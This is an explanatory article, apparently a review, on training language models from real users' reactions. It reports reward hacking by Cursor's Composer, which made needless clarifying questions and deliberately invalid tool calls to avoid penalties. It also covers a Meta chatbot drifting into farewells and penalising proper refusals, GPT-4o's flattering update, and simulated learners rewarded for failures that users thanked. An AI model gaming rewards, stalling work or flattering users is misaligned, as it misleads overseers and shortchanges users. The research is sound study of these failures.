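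Composer learned to avoid difficult edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and it began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. The editing rate fell steeply until engineers noticed and changed the reward function. Tab's rule also gives 0 for doing nothing, which suited the engineers' aim of having Tab hold back, but a similar gap in Composer's rule made it hold back too much.

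The other exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Training could encourage broken calls without ever rewarding them, probably because the probability it removed from other responses had to be redistributed. If genuine attempts at a hard task fail nine times in ten, training keeps making them less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely. Since the program discarded the broken calls, nothing made them less likely again.

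### Does a higher reward mean a better model?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any stage from recording to reward may contain a flaw. They argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users who need working code will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

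This conditional statement is true if "better" means better at giving users what they want. But it is equally true of a hand-written reward function, so it isn't a reason to prefer users' reactions. The argument depends on the condition being met, and it wasn't in either of Cursor's examples. When Composer broke a tool call, the user may well have been annoyed, but the program discarded the example, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Engineers discovered Composer's unnecessary questions by monitoring how often it edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

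The condition also has to hold for behaviour that training has yet to produce, so learning from real users doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

Jackson and colleagues' more modest claim, that each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report, is easier to accept, since frequent releases let engineers respond within hours. But engineers can only respond to exploits that somebody notices. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a fault in the edit appears a month later, the programmer will probably have kept the edit, and the model will already have received its reward.

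### Hearts from real users

A trial at Meta provides better evidence about what happens when a model learns to please its users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Among new users, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies given hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

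Hearts are still rare, at about one reply in a thousand. The researchers labelled each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a reward model on a million examples, oversampled so that 10% had hearts. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from real users. None of those versions had been trained on the score.

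Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
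|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. It is too large to be due to chance, although the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one person may send many. The smaller gain is less certain (p = 0.034).

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight answered each unclear message with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

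Real users gave more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, but the helpfulness score fell, so even a perfect predictor of hearts would not have solved the problem. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where that may be part of what people want. But the reward model also penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

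### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

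OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

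This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is more informative about why the checks failed. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, training on ratings will encourage agreement, which will then look like an improvement in a test based on ratings.

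Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision. It said that concerns about behaviour could in future block a model's release even if its metrics were good, and that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that users tire of, but not if the flattery changed what satisfied them.

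Other developers also keep users' reactions in a secondary role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, combines a main reward from a preference model with smaller rewards from models that predict what users will do. The stated reason is that user signals remain noisy even after heavy filtering. Noise is a milder problem than bias, because collecting more ratings can average out noise but not a liking for agreement that most users share.

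### When the user can't see the result

A user's reaction can also mislead because the user doesn't know whether the model succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small language models. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", most lasting 14 days and some a year.

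Most of the models shopped in a simulated online store, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. One type of judge was a separate, frozen model that read the user's reaction without seeing what the learner had done. It scored clear praise as 100, acceptance as 80, a complaint about one detail as 20 and rejection as 0, and marked ambiguous reactions as unclear. The learner trained at full weight on attempts that scored 100 and at half weight on those that scored 80. It did not train on attempts that drew unclear reactions.

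| Judge | Shopping score on day 14 (13 at the start) | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | About 63 | 61 after a year |
| The learner itself, after hearing the user | 15–23 on average | 5 after a year |
| A reader that only scores reactions | 55 and 57 in two lives, 0–3 in three | Not tested |
| A reader that first checks for a clear verdict | 53–60 in four lives, 0 in one | 9–22 and 0 on day 60 |

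The three collapses occurred because the reader mistook politeness for approval. In one case, the learner bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the top score, and the learner trained on the failed attempt that night. Checking first whether the user had judged the result cut such misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%. But clear approval was rare, so the learner got about two training examples a day, and its performance declined after the second week even though nearly all the examples were correct. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

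Across 97 shopping lives of 14 days, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failed attempts as lessons. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 learners that had a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

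In a second set of experiments, the models handled customer service requests, and the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether a request had been completed. The reader interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

A better reader could not have solved this. Let z be the true outcome, o what the user sees and y the reaction. If the outcome affects the reaction only through what the user sees, then P(y|o,z) = P(y|o), and by Bayes' rule

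P(z|y,o) = P(z|o).

Once we know what the user saw, the reaction tells us nothing more about the outcome. Suppose a model tells customers that it has cancelled their flights, which is true 20% of the time, and 90% of them say thank you either way. The probability that the flights are cancelled, given the thanks, is

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2,

the same as before. Asking a million customers would only give a more precise estimate of how often the message pleases people. If the model trains on their thanks, it learns to write pleasing messages.

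Reactions can even be more positive after failures than after successes. In the airline tasks, before any training, the reader found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, probably partly because the right response was sometimes to refuse a request. Heart reactions at Meta had the same bias against proper refusals.

The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, saw its score on customer-service exams fall from 23% to 4% after 30 days of learning from user reactions. Learning from true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%. With only three lives in each group, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and those that learned from reactions averaged 2%.

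All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the shoppers' behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often real people thank a model for a failure. The shopping models also learned little beyond completing a purchase, which is an easy skill to lose. But the argument about what users can see doesn't depend on these details. It suggests trusting a reaction only when the user could check the result, and Kongsilp proposes adding later evidence such as returned goods or cancelled bookings. Programmers can check results more easily than the airline customers because they can run the code, but they will still keep an edit that contains a security hole if nobody finds it.

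### One piece of feedback per task

Even well-informed users seldom want to judge several attempts at the same task. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a model that gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback, a score with a comment. The score for a poor attempt doesn't show what a better one would have looked like, a problem they call an exploration bottleneck.

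Their method lets the model practise after the user has moved on:

1. The program saves a copy of the files before the model starts the task.
2. After the user's feedback arrives, the model makes seven more attempts on separate copies.
3. A frozen version of the original model writes a marking guide, based on the task, the first attempt and the feedback. It then scores the new attempts against this guide.
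4. The learner trains on how each new attempt compares with the average of the seven.

That average excludes the user's score because the frozen model tends to give higher scores. If the model gave 0.7 to an attempt that the user would have given 0.5, mixing the two scales would make the attempt the user scored look worse than an equally good one scored by the model. When all the scores come from the same scorer, a constant upward bias cancels out.

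Scoring errors that differ between attempts don't cancel. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring attempt beats making a single attempt, on average, if the best attempt's expected quality exceeds a single attempt's by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest such error. Suppose the quality of an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One attempt averages 0.5 and the best of seven averages 0.875, a gain of 0.375, so the method can tolerate errors of up to about 0.19.

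They tested the method on a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, using the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT. Over the research stream, the model trained this way scored on average 10.7 points more than the same model without training, compared with a gain of 5.6 points from reinforcement learning on the single attempts. On the office tasks, the method gained 4.5 points, while learning from single attempts lost 0.4. In a short test on the research tasks, the method still beat the untrained model when feedback had a 0.8 probability of being misleading, probably because the marking guide also drew on the task itself.

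The user in these experiments was another language model, which had a hidden list of marking criteria and could inspect the finished files. The results therefore show what one informed judgement can achieve, but not what happens when a person misses the main fault. The method also moves most of the judging from the user to a frozen model, which scores seven attempts that the user never sees.

### Learning from words without a score

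When a shopper writes "I said size 9", the message identifies the mistake, and reducing it to a reward of 20 out of 100 loses most of that information. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the text of such messages to train a model, working with records from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The model writes a reply without seeing the customer's next message, and a copy of the model then rereads the reply with that message. The model being trained adjusts its probabilities towards the words to which the informed copy gives higher probability, so the correction applies to particular words instead of the whole reply.

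The system still converts purchases into numerical rewards. The learner ranks the available products, and its reward is higher the closer the purchased product is to the top, from 1 for first place to 0 for anything outside the top ten. The program discards messages in which the customer changes the subject or gives up, on the grounds that they reveal little about the recommendation. Some customers presumably give up because the recommendations were bad, so this rule may exclude some of the clearest failures. The method improved recommendations and replies in tests on past records, which can't show how customers would have responded to the new replies.

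*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses no numerical reward. The model writes notes on what it has learned from earlier attempts, and is then trained to act as it would if it could read them. Over repeated rounds it solved more puzzles, with shorter answers. The feedback came from two text games, which accurately reported whether each move had worked. Users of a deployed model can't always provide this information, since a customer who doesn't know that a booking has failed can't report the failure.
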